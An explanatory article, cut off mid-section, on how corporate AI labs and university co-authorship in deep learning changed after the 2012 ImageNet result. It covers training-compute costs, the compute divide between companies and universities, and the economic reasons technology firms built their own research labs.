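# Corporate research labs and university co-authorship in deep learning after 2012

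## Deep learning in 2012 and how companies and universities worked together before it

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers in a layered mathematical model. It underlies modern image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Most deep learning research has come from universities and from corporate labs, which are company research groups that often publish their work. University and company researchers have long written papers together. After 2012, companies' role in the field grew quickly, and many academics began to worry that the partnership was breaking down.

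### Neural networks and the 2012 ImageNet contest

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the sum, giving the output f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The outputs of one layer are inputs to the next. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

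Training sets the network's parameters. The program runs an example, such as a photograph of a leopard, through the network, compares the output with the right answer and computes an error score L. It then works out how L would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers L: w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this with more examples, going through the whole collection many times. Training takes a great many steps, but each consists mostly of multiplications and additions that a machine can do in parallel.

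A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does this kind of side-by-side arithmetic, performing far more operations at once than an ordinary processor (CPU). Manufacturers developed GPUs for video games and animation. Researchers began to repurpose them for AI only in the late 2000s, according to Ahmed and Wahed's *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), a study of 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences.

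The ImageNet contest made GPUs standard equipment. ImageNet is a public collection of more than 14 million photographs, which university researchers assembled and paid online workers to label. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly competition on a subset of it. Teams trained their programs on labelled photographs from 1,000 categories, then submitted guesses for test photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret. A program could make five guesses per photograph and succeeded if any of them was right. The 2012 contest used about 1.4 million images, while the best-known earlier contest of this kind had about 20,000 images and 20 categories, according to the organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

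Nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet competition in 2010 or 2011, when the winning error rates were 28.2% and 25.8%. The only one in 2012 came from Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, all at the University of Toronto. They trained their network, now known as AlexNet, on two consumer graphics cards, and it had 60 million parameters. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. The team also used dropout, a new technique that randomly switches off units during training so that the network relies less on any one of them. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using an older kind of method.

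Comparing those two entries is more reliable than comparing results across years, because the organisers changed some of the categories from year to year. The older methods had also stalled, as Tokyo's second-place score in 2012 was slightly worse than the winning score in 2011. AlexNet also won the contest's other main task, marking where in the picture the object was, with 34.2% error against 50.0% for the next team, although Russakovsky and colleagues judged its method for that task the weaker of the two.

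The vast majority of contest entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and by 2014 nearly all did. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, as saying that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks before the 2012 contest.

The 2012 result that led companies to rush into deep learning came from three people at a university, using hardware a student could buy and data anyone could download. The most advanced experiments soon needed larger budgets.

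### Company and university researchers before 2012

The ImageNet entry lists give a fair picture of which groups were working together. The first three contests drew 21 teams in total. Six included a company lab, and five of those six also listed an outside research institution. NEC Labs America, the research arm of the Japanese electronics company, won in 2010 with partners from the University of Illinois and Rutgers. Xerox's European research centre, which won in 2011, shared two entries in 2012 with a group at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. Mixed teams had no obvious advantage over university groups, and IBM's joint entry with Georgia Tech came near the bottom in 2010.

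Microsoft Research was the most visible of the older labs at AI conferences. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) counts joint papers, those with at least one university and one company among their authors' affiliations, at AAAI and IJCAI, two of the field's large general conferences. Microsoft Research Asia, the lab's Beijing branch, led other institutions in joint papers from 2011 to 2017, though its count was small at first, with 15 in 2011.

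Before 2012, companies and universities used largely similar equipment. Computing power had roughly doubled every two years for decades, and most researchers bought general-purpose machines and waited for better ones. Ahmed and Wahed write that every researcher relied mainly on CPUs, so people competed on the quality of their algorithms. This is slightly overstated, since the University of Amsterdam's 2011 ImageNet entry used a GPU to train an older type of classifier, and speech researchers were also using GPUs. But a lab could buy such cards with an ordinary grant, so access to computing power still differed little between companies and universities. Ahmed and Wahed also found that, before 2012, companies contributed to a similar proportion of papers at AI conferences and at other computer science conferences.

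People and ideas also moved between universities and companies, and speech recognition is the best-documented case. Two Toronto graduate students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, began applying deep networks to speech in 2009, according to the University of Toronto's *Leading breakthroughs in speech recognition software at Microsoft, Google, IBM*. Dahl, who had experience training these networks, then interned at Microsoft Research in Redmond, where he wrote a paper on large-vocabulary speech recognition with Dong Yu and others. Yu presented it at Microsoft Research Asia in October 2010, where it interested Frank Seide, a researcher there, and the two began collaborating, according to Microsoft's *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*. Rick Rashid of Microsoft later described the gain as a drop in the word error rate from 20–25% to roughly 15%.

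By the autumn of 2012, research groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had enough shared experience with deep neural networks to write an overview together. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explained how these networks could replace a component that most speech recognisers had used to match short stretches of sound to parts of words. Its eleven authors came from all four groups, which were in some respects rivals.

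Ahmed and Wahed treat the 2012 ImageNet result as a shock that nobody in the wider field had anticipated, and use it as the dividing line in their statistics. That seems right for image recognition but less so for speech, where three large companies already had people working on deep networks, partly through students who came from Toronto. The ImageNet result led the rest of the field to adopt a method that had shown promise in one area, and some companies had a head start because of their university ties.

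### The wider retreat of corporate science

Corporate science in general was shrinking while AI labs were getting ready to expand. The leading American corporate labs (AT&T's Bell Labs, DuPont, IBM, Xerox) had their best years between the 1930s and the 1980s. In the 1960s, DuPont's scientists published more in the leading American chemistry journal than those of MIT and Caltech combined. DuPont's output fell from 749 articles in 1994 to 245 in 2015, while its patents more than doubled between 1994 and 2012 (Arora and Belenzon 2023, *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*).

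The main evidence that DuPont was typical comes from *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018). The study matched 4,068 publicly listed American companies that did research and held at least one patent to 452,297 scientific articles with at least one company author between 1980 and 2006. Publishing declined across a range of industries, partly because new firms published little or nothing, but firms with established research programmes also cut back markedly. The stock market came to put a lower value on a company's publications, and buyers paid less for them in acquisitions, while patents kept their value.

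Two findings suggest that companies did less science, rather than simply publishing less of it, though they don't rule out secrecy. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the work, discusses them most fully. Publishing declined most steeply in basic research and in high-impact journals, whereas a company protecting its secrets would hold back applied findings first. Acquirers also paid less for firms with scientific ability, which secrecy would not explain. The same paper found a similar pattern among European firms, except in biotechnology.

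The reasons for the decline are less settled. It had become easier to buy inventions from universities and start-ups, especially after the Bayh-Dole Act, a 1980 American law, encouraged universities to license their discoveries. The 2015 paper tied the decline to foreign competition and to companies narrowing their range of products, since a firm with fewer lines of business has fewer uses for an unexpected discovery. It found no evidence that companies were finding it harder to keep the benefits of their own research. Later work by two of the same authors and Lia Sheer, which Arora and Belenzon summarise, revised that conclusion. Between 1985 and 2015, the rate of citation to a company's published science grew faster in rivals' patents than in the company's own. Economists call the value that rivals gain in this way a spillover.

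Arora and Belenzon name artificial intelligence as a field where the corporate lab still flourishes, and Ahmed and Wahed describe the growth of company research in AI as contradicting the general trend. The contrast is real, but the measurements behind it are not quite comparable. Arora and his co-authors counted articles in science and engineering journals. Computer scientists publish much of their best work elsewhere, so a journal count could miss much of what corporate computing labs were doing even before 2012. The question is why technology companies paid for open research while chemical and electronics companies were giving it up.

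### Why co-authored conference papers serve as evidence

Computer scientists publish mainly in conference proceedings, whereas most other scientists publish mainly in journals. Other researchers review the full papers submitted, and the top conferences accept only some of them. Universities give these papers heavy weight when awarding permanent posts, and the papers influence what the field works on next. Arora and colleagues note that publishing and going to conferences may be the most effective way for a firm to stay in touch with outside science, and that permission to publish can help it recruit. Conference proceedings therefore include both company and university research, selected under the same rules, with the authors' employers printed under each title.

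Co-authorship is an attractive measure of partnership. In 1983 the information scientist K. Subramanyam gave four reasons for using it, which *The role of information asymmetry in the market for university-industry research collaboration* (2018) repeats: the record does not change over time, it is inexpensive to collect, it is a number, and counting it does not disturb what is being studied. Contracts and consulting agreements lack these advantages, and most are private.

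The weaknesses of co-authorship as a measure of collaboration are also well known. Katz and Martin (1997), in *What is Research Collaboration?*, called it only a partial indicator and pointed out that a paper can appear to be a collaboration between two institutions even when no two people worked together. This can happen when a professor who also has a post at a company writes a paper alone and lists both affiliations. People are also sometimes listed as authors as a courtesy or for minor help.

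The opposite error, missing a partnership that leaves no joint paper, is harder to detect. Lundberg, Tomson and Lundkvist (2006), in *Collaboration uncovered*, measured it at one medical university by comparing its joint papers with its records of company funding. The two sources together listed 436 companies. A third of the companies that had funded the university had never published with it, and only 16% of those that had published with it appeared in the funding records. This implies roughly 400 companies with joint papers and about 100 funders, with some 65 in both groups. In at least one case the two measures moved in opposite directions over time. The proportions are probably different for machine learning departments, but there is little reason to think the problem goes away.

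In AI, co-authorship records leave out research gifts, student fellowships, access to company data or computing credits, paid consulting, and conversations during internships and workshops. They also leave out help that universities give companies. Companies that trained their systems on ImageNet were using years of work by university researchers, which their author lists would not show. A count of joint papers therefore measures only one kind of partnership. A fall in the count may mean that people are working together less, or in ways that no longer end in a shared publication.

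### What "decline" can mean

People who say that academic partnership with AI companies has declined may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A claim that joint papers have declined can refer to their number or to the joint share, which is joint papers divided by all papers in the set. Suppose a conference publishes 1,000 papers in one year, 200 of them joint, and 3,000 papers some years later, 450 of them joint. The number of joint papers has more than doubled while the joint share has fallen from 20% to 15%, so a report of growth and a report of decline would both be right. A falling share does not show by itself that companies are working less with universities, because the share also falls when universities publish more among themselves.

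The remaining claim is that universities no longer help build the largest models. Testing it requires counting models. One way to do this, which Eastwood describes in MIT Sloan's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, is to rank each year's models by number of parameters and record what kind of institution made the top ones. A conference may publish thousands of papers a year, but only a handful of models are the largest of their time. University researchers could disappear from all the teams building them while the number of joint papers kept growing, since a joint paper can be about a small model, a dataset, theory, or the faults of a system the company built alone. A university could also, in principle, co-author a leading model in a year when its other work with companies was declining.

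## Why large experiments became too costly for most university groups

Universities can help build the largest models only if they can pay for the experiments or find a partner who will. In 2012 cost was a minor obstacle, since AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. By the mid-2020s, renting the chips for one of the largest training runs cost more than $100 million.

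### What a training run costs

Four numbers determine the rental cost of a training run:

- F, the training compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. The usual unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation.
- s is the chip's rated speed in operations per second.
- u is utilisation, the fraction of the rated speed that the run achieves. It is below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or from other chips.
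- p is the price of using one chip for an hour.

An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

chip-hours = F ÷ (s × u × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × p

AlexNet needs about 0.7 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition, to classify one photograph. Training also requires calculating how the error depends on every parameter, which roughly triples the work, to about 4.3 billion operations per photograph. The Toronto team went through 1.2 million training photographs about 90 times, so F, the total number of training operations, is 4.3×10⁹ × 1.2×10⁶ × 90, or roughly 5×10¹⁷. As a rough check, the team used two cards, each rated at about 1.6×10¹² operations per second, and reported a training time of five to six days. At full speed, the cards could have done about 1.5×10¹⁸ operations in that time, so the estimate implies a utilisation of about a third, which is plausible.

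Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation it does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second and could train AlexNet in about 20 minutes. At $2 an hour, that costs 70 cents.

The largest training runs of the mid-2020s typically used about 10²⁶ operations. At 4×10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, such a run takes 2.5×10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours, and costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Finishing in 100 days would require about 29,000 chips running at once.

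| Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Time on eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10¹⁷ (AlexNet) | 0.35 | $0.70 | under 3 minutes |
| 10²³ | 69,000 | $140,000 | 1 year |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $14 million | 99 years |
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | $140 million | 990 years |

The $2 price is a round assumption, but it is close to what a university would have paid. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) reported that reserving a machine with eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, or $1.86 per chip-hour. Owning such a machine cost less than $200,000, or under 57 cents per chip-hour if it runs continuously for five years. This is why most universities buy chips rather than rent them.

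*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the cost of smaller runs, of 10²³ operations, at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which is somewhat higher than the estimate in the table. The gap probably comes from older chips and lower utilisation.

### How training runs grew so large

Training a language model takes about F ≈ 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a token passes through the network, and calculating the corrections afterwards takes about four more operations, for a total of six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of text would need about 10²⁶ operations. Doubling both the model and the text quadruples the number of operations.

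For years, the need for hand-labelled examples, like those in ImageNet, kept training datasets small. Language models learn to predict the next token, so the text itself provides the correct answers and developers can train on as much of it as they can collect. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) credit this method, known as self-supervised learning, with making computing power one of the main bottlenecks in the field.

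They also report that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, whereas chips have traditionally taken two years to double in power. The worked examples fit that pace. Going from AlexNet to 10²⁶ operations is a 200-million-fold increase, or nearly 28 doublings, which would take just under 14 years. Over the same period, chips became roughly 750 times faster, from about 5×10¹¹ useful operations per second on each of AlexNet's cards to 4×10¹⁴ on an H100. A run at the largest scale still needs about 260,000 times as many chip-hours as AlexNet did.

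The cost of the largest training runs is a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary machine-learning paper, because most papers involve no run that large. Besiroglu and colleagues report that since late 2015, companies have regularly produced models that use 10 to 100 times as much computing power as typical models of the same date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has identified only 33 publicly disclosed models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more.

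### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the cost of one successful run, but a research result usually takes many. For Pythia-1B, a small open language model with a billion parameters, Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps on four A100 chips. From these they estimated that a full run would take 41 days with default software settings and 18 days with the best settings they found. A group that wanted to compare five versions of the model, training each three times to account for chance variation, would need 15 runs. Even with the best settings, these would take 270 days on the same four chips, assuming no failed runs or changes to the experiment.

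*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) summarises a workshop that the US National Science Foundation funded in May 2024. Participants described groups working from one conference deadline to the next, running experiments continuously and rethinking their plans when some fail. National supercomputers are poorly suited to this work. To get time on one, researchers must write a proposal setting out what they will do and what they expect to find, which is hard when the research is exploratory. They then wait in a queue, which is a particular problem just before a deadline.

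Many groups don't run the experiments they can't afford. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that this slows the whole field down, and give the example of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. Researchers at first credited its success largely to its loss function (the formula for the error score), and it took years for someone to run the controlled comparisons that showed they had given it too much credit. Universities would be a natural place for such comparisons, but each one requires training models from scratch several times.

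Engineering adds to the cost. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers have to split it across many chips that exchange partial results. Besiroglu and colleagues describe this as a discipline that needs dedicated staff, and note that people have to fix machines that fail during long runs. Companies employ engineers for this. In universities, a machine-learning PhD is often the work of one student or a small team, and Gil and Jha report that graduate students commonly run their group's computers, replacing failed machines and updating software. Their participants thought that this took time from research and taught the students little of value.

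More money does not always get a university group the data it needs. Anyone could download ImageNet, but a group cannot rent a company's records of how people use its products the way it rents computing time. Hospitals and other institutions hold data that privacy rules make hard to share, and Gil and Jha's participants said that this severely limits AI research on real problems that need a lot of data. A university group can sometimes get company data by working with the company, which gives it a reason to collaborate even when it has enough chips.

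### What hardware university groups have

The gap in computing power between company and university researchers is known as the compute divide. In its best-known measurement, Besiroglu and colleagues examined the hardware described in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Teams with at least one company author reported hardware about five times as powerful, on average, as teams without one. About 30% of the company-linked teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic teams, while others had equipment similar to that of academic teams.

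This measurement compares the theoretical top speed of each team's chips and ignores how long the team used them, so the gap in total computation could be larger or smaller than five-fold. A few very large set-ups can also raise an average considerably. Most important for the question of partnership, joint papers count on the company side. Some people on the better-equipped teams were university researchers with access to a company's machines, so the five-fold gap partly reflects the computing power they gained by working with a company.

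The measurement also covers only people who got a paper into the same conference. The gap between an ordinary university group and the teams behind the largest models is far wider, as a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues shows. In April 2024 they asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions around the world how much computing power they could use for a project. A typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time, while better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or between 8 and 16 for days. Only 10% had access to any H100s, and 85% had no budget for renting chips online.

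A better-off university group running four A100s for four weeks at 40% utilisation can do about 1.2×10²¹ operations. That is some 2,400 times what AlexNet needed, but about one 80,000th of the 10²⁶ used for the leading models. A student in 2024 could run experiments that nobody could have run in 2012, but the gap in computation between university groups and the leading models had grown from nothing to a factor of tens of thousands.

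University groups also had trouble using the chips they had. Two thirds of the respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers 3 out of 5 or lower, and 41% said that their cluster could not spread one job over several machines, which rules out most large models. One reported waiting up to two or three days for a turn. The survey was small and spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack channels, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. Gil and Jha describe American universities in broadly similar terms, with small clusters in individual labs and a few hundred data-centre chips shared across a campus or region.

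Access to computing hardware varies widely between institutions. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only one desktop computer with four consumer graphics cards. Switzerland was about to give its universities shared access to 10,000 H100 GPUs through a public programme.

A group with few chips can train a model on cheaper hardware if it can wait longer. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four H100s, costing about $130,000, would train Pythia-1B in 8 days, while two consumer cards, costing about $4,000 in total, would take 108 days. Waiting is impractical for larger models, since the same two cards would need almost 20 years to train one with seven billion parameters.

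These surveys date from the spring of 2024, and companies have bought many more chips since. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A university that bought no chips in that time would have fallen further behind companies.

### Whether computing costs push universities out of a topic

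If costs matter this much, academic-only papers should make up a shrinking share of papers in the topics that depend most on computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues tested this with about 1.2 million papers on the 25 largest machine-learning topics in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They measured a topic's dependence on computing power by counting words such as "GPU", "parallelism", "billion" and "expensive" in its abstracts. They took the most common words in abstracts that introduced models trained with at least 10¹⁹ operations and chose those that seemed related to large-scale computing.

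Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in a topic's use of words related to computing power was associated with a 1.73% fall in its share of academic-only papers. The fall was 2.43% in natural language processing and 2.76% in language modelling. The overall association is modest. If it scaled proportionally, a topic whose use of these words rose by half would lose less than a tenth of its academic-only share.

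The correlation between growth in compute words and a falling academic-only share of papers may not reflect cause and effect, for three reasons. First, compute words grew by 33.0% in company abstracts and by 17.8% in academic ones, so when companies move into a topic because it has become profitable, the word count rises and the academic-only share falls, even if no university group lacks resources. Second, the academic-only share could also fall because of more partnership, since adding a company researcher to an academic team makes its paper a joint one. Third, some of the words, such as "size", "memory" and "engineering", are common in papers that need little computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues say that the overall pattern holds under reasonable changes to the word list, which answers the third objection but not the first two. A stronger test would follow similar university groups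 before and after some of them gained more computing power.

### Whether researchers feel short of computing power

The main evidence against treating computing power as the obstacle is a 2022 survey of American AI researchers, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. About two thirds of those who finished worked in universities and most of the rest in companies. Thinking of their most significant project of the past five years, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of computing power and 51% for unique data. Asked what they would do first if their budget doubled, about half said they would hire people and about a fifth said they would buy computing power.

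Researchers abandoned or turned down projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of computing power, and 43% had never rejected a project because they were short of computing power. However, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for that reason.

Academics and company researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours (hours of use of a single chip) for their most computation-heavy project. This doesn't necessarily contradict the five-fold hardware gap at NeurIPS, because the two studies measured different things and GPU-hours don't account for chip speed. By Khandelwal and colleagues' figures, an A100 data-centre chip is more than four times as fast as the RTX 3090, a consumer card common in universities. Academics could therefore use as many GPU-hours as companies and still do much less computation. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but still prefer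 GPU-hours to dollars, partly because many academics use university machines that cost them nothing.

Respondents were generally not alarmed about computing power, but heavy users were. The more a respondent had used, the more they worried about having enough in future, and academics who had used the most were the most worried group. Academics were also more likely than company researchers to say that their needs had grown faster than their access.

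The survey is less reassuring than it appears from its headline result. Researchers choose projects that they can finish, and someone who has never tried to train a large model will not report having given one up. One respondent said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Gil and Jha also describe academics steering their research towards what their equipment allows. Gelles and colleagues collected their responses before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew far more attention to large language models, and the respondents made up less than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on their list.

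The survey shows that computing power was not the main worry of most AI researchers in 2022. Gil and Jha provide independent support for this, reporting that students do much of the academic work in AI, in well-defined pieces that need only small or medium amounts of computing power. The compute divide matters most for the minority of research that needs very large models, which includes much of the work that companies and the public care about.

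### Why cheaper training need not close the gap

Models can improve without more training compute. Better network designs, training methods and choice of data can produce the same ability from fewer operations, which researchers call algorithmic progress. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released internal company figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or less than $140 million each in rented chips by the formula above.

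Some of the gains came after the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives the example of the successive models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of abilities. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, can explain such differences. It also needs computing power, but the 10²⁶ figure already includes this, according to a forum post that passes on a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

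More efficient training methods help universities in absolute terms. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a group could train Pythia-1B with about a third of the chip time its developers originally used, which would put the experiment within reach of more groups. But companies can use the same methods, and if a company keeps a method it found secret, only that company benefits. A tenfold saving available to everyone would leave a group with a thousandth of a company's computing power at the same relative disadvantage. Even after a tenfold saving, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $14 million.

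Finding better algorithms also takes computing power, because researchers have to test many ideas to find the few that work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Tadepalli applies the model to Anthropic and presents it as one of several possible forms, but it also gives a rough idea of a university's position. A group with as much research labour as a company team but a thousandth of its computing power would progress at 0.001^0.45, or about 4.5%, of the team's speed. The exact figure is unreliable, but the reasoning is sound. Cheap training runs do not help a university group much if finding ways to make training cheaper is itself expensive.

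Anthropic co-founder McCandlish said that computing resources remain an important foundation for AI research but are a poor guide to how fast models improve, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Anthropic's spending supports this. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, another analysis for Epoch AI, by Josh You, puts the company's computing and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. A $140 million training run would be about 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Some of the rest pays for running Claude for customers, and the published totals do not show how much is left for research. The company told investors that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", and it has committed between $542 billion and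 $567 billion to future computing and infrastructure, as Forlini (2026) reported from its stock-market filing in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

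## Why technology companies built their own research labs

Google, Facebook and Baidu built their own deep learning labs while many large companies in other industries were cutting their own science and moving towards cheaper arrangements with universities. Giving a professor a grant, licensing a patent or joining a university group on a paper costs far less than running a lab with its own staff and machines. Economists' work on corporate research offers several reasons why the three companies built labs anyway.

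### Understanding outside research

A company that does no research of its own may be unable to use anyone else's. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used that term for a company's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the company's staff already know. On this view, research produces both findings and staff who can follow the field. Those staff can be worth paying for even if rivals read every finding, because they let the company respond quickly when someone else makes a breakthrough.

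Hiring experts when the need arises is only a partial substitute for an in-house lab. New technical staff take a long time to become useful, because they have to learn the company's products, its procedures and which colleagues know what. Cohen and Levinthal quote a Bell Labs manager who argued that the lab should stay inside the telephone company AT&T because researchers must be "closely coupled to the problems and challenges where innovation is needed".

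They also described a trap they called lockout. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to tell which new results matter, so it sees no reason to start again, and catching up costs more the longer it waits. In 2012 Microsoft and Google already employed speech researchers who used deep networks and could judge how important AlexNet was. A company without such staff would have had to rely on someone else's judgment.

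Absorptive capacity is a good reason to have a lab, but it can't explain why technology companies expanded research while others cut it. In Cohen and Levinthal's data, chemicals and electrical equipment were the industries where companies spent more on research when findings leaked easily to others, as the theory predicts, though the result was weaker in one of their statistical models. Chemical companies such as DuPont therefore had a reason to keep their scientists, but they still let many of them go.

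### Data, products and customers

Inventors often fail to profit from their inventions. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revision of a 1986 paper, gives the example of EMI, the British company that invented the CAT scanner. EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year, while companies that entered the market later did better.

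Teece argues that an invention earns money only in combination with what he calls complementary assets, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales service. If patents and secrecy protect the invention well, the inventor has time to acquire these assets. If protection is weak, the profit tends to go to whoever already has them. His example of an invention that is almost impossible to protect is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for making the best use of limited resources. A neural network design is similarly hard to protect, since a competent team can rebuild it from a published description.

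A better way to recognise photographs was worth much more money to a company that stored its users' photographs than to a university. Distillation, a way of training a small network to imitate a large one, also had more commercial value to a company. Researchers at Cornell published the basic idea in 2006. Nearly a decade later, Hinton and two colleagues at Google extended it and tested it on the company's own speech and image data. Networks small enough to run on a phone are especially valuable to Google because it develops Android, the most widely used phone software.

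Teece separates general-purpose assets from those specialised to an invention. Chips are closer to the first kind, because any company with enough money can rent them, while a company's user data and popular products are hard to buy at any price. Hartmann and Henkel also favoured data as the explanation in a 2020 study of 15,000 papers from five AI conferences. According to the summary in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023), they argued that companies do fundamental AI research mainly because data is central to their business, and owning so much of it gives them an advantage over universities. Motives can't be inferred from counts of papers, so this is an interpretation of the trend. In a thesis based on case studies and a survey, Hartmann also found that whether data gives a company an edge depends on what the company sells.

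### Rivals and private data

Research that helps a company may help its competitors too. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, set out the trade-off in a model with two companies, only one of which does research. That company's payoff is

v = Π(d₀, d₁) − φ(r)·d₀ − γ·r

Here Π is the company's profit, which rises with its own innovation d₀ and falls with its rival's, d₁. The company does r units of research at a cost of γ each. Each unit of innovation costs φ(r), which falls as the company does more research. But the rival also learns from this research, so the rival's costs fall too and it usually innovates more. The company should add research until the saving on its own innovation from one more unit of research just covers γ plus the profit it loses to a stronger rival.

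The paper compares its model with records of 3,807 American companies between 1980 and 2015. Investors put a higher value on a company's scientific papers when its own patents cited them, and a lower value when rivals' patents did. The paper doesn't claim that one caused the other, and its sample contains only manufacturers, so it leaves out companies like Google and Facebook. The model still suggests why those two could share their research freely. A competitor that copied a method for recognising faces would not gain Facebook's billion users by doing so.

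A company that pays a university for research has less control over when competitors learn the results. Students need publications to get jobs, and universities will often accept a delay in publishing but are reluctant to accept permanent secrecy. A company with its own research staff can publish at once, wait until the product is out, or keep the results secret.

Companies cannot share some of their data with outsiders. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the search records of about 650,000 users for research, with numbers in place of names. Reporters from *The New York Times* soon identified one of the users from her searches, and AOL apologised and withdrew the files. After that, companies with useful but private records had good reason to take on researchers as employees or interns, who could use the data under company rules.

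### Know-how that moves with people

Much of deep learning was hard to learn from papers. Ahmed and Wahed point out that researchers have a limited understanding of why it works, which is partly why they have written down so little of the craft. People learn it by training networks and watching them fail. Teece argues more generally that unwritten skill is hard to pass on unless those who have it can demonstrate it. A company that gives a university a grant gets the paper, but the student who learned how to make the method work may take a job with a competitor.

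*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that companies need researchers more than published papers. The study covers listed American companies from 1980 to 2015. Scientific progress can raise university and company research at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether one affects the other. To separate these effects, the study uses changes in federal research budgets that resulted from the political make-up of congressional committees.

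Additional university papers in a company's fields had little effect on its research or patents. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical difference within the data) in the number of PhD dissertations close to its work increased its patents by about 53% and its scientific papers by about 22%. University patents had the opposite effect, reducing the company's own research, perhaps because start-ups used them to compete with it.

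These results fit a version of absorptive capacity in which a company absorbs outside science by employing the people who did it. They are harder to reconcile with the simplest version, in which company scientists read university papers and turn them into products. The study covers all industries and provides little direct evidence about deep learning.

### When a lab pays for itself

These reasons all affect the same comparison. Suppose a company has N research projects a year that it could do in its own lab or pay a university to do. Let V_in be the average value that the company captures from a project done inside, and V_out the value it captures from the same project done outside. Let F be the yearly cost of having a lab at all, which covers senior staff, engineers and machines, however many projects it takes on. The lab pays when

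N × (V_in − V_out) > F

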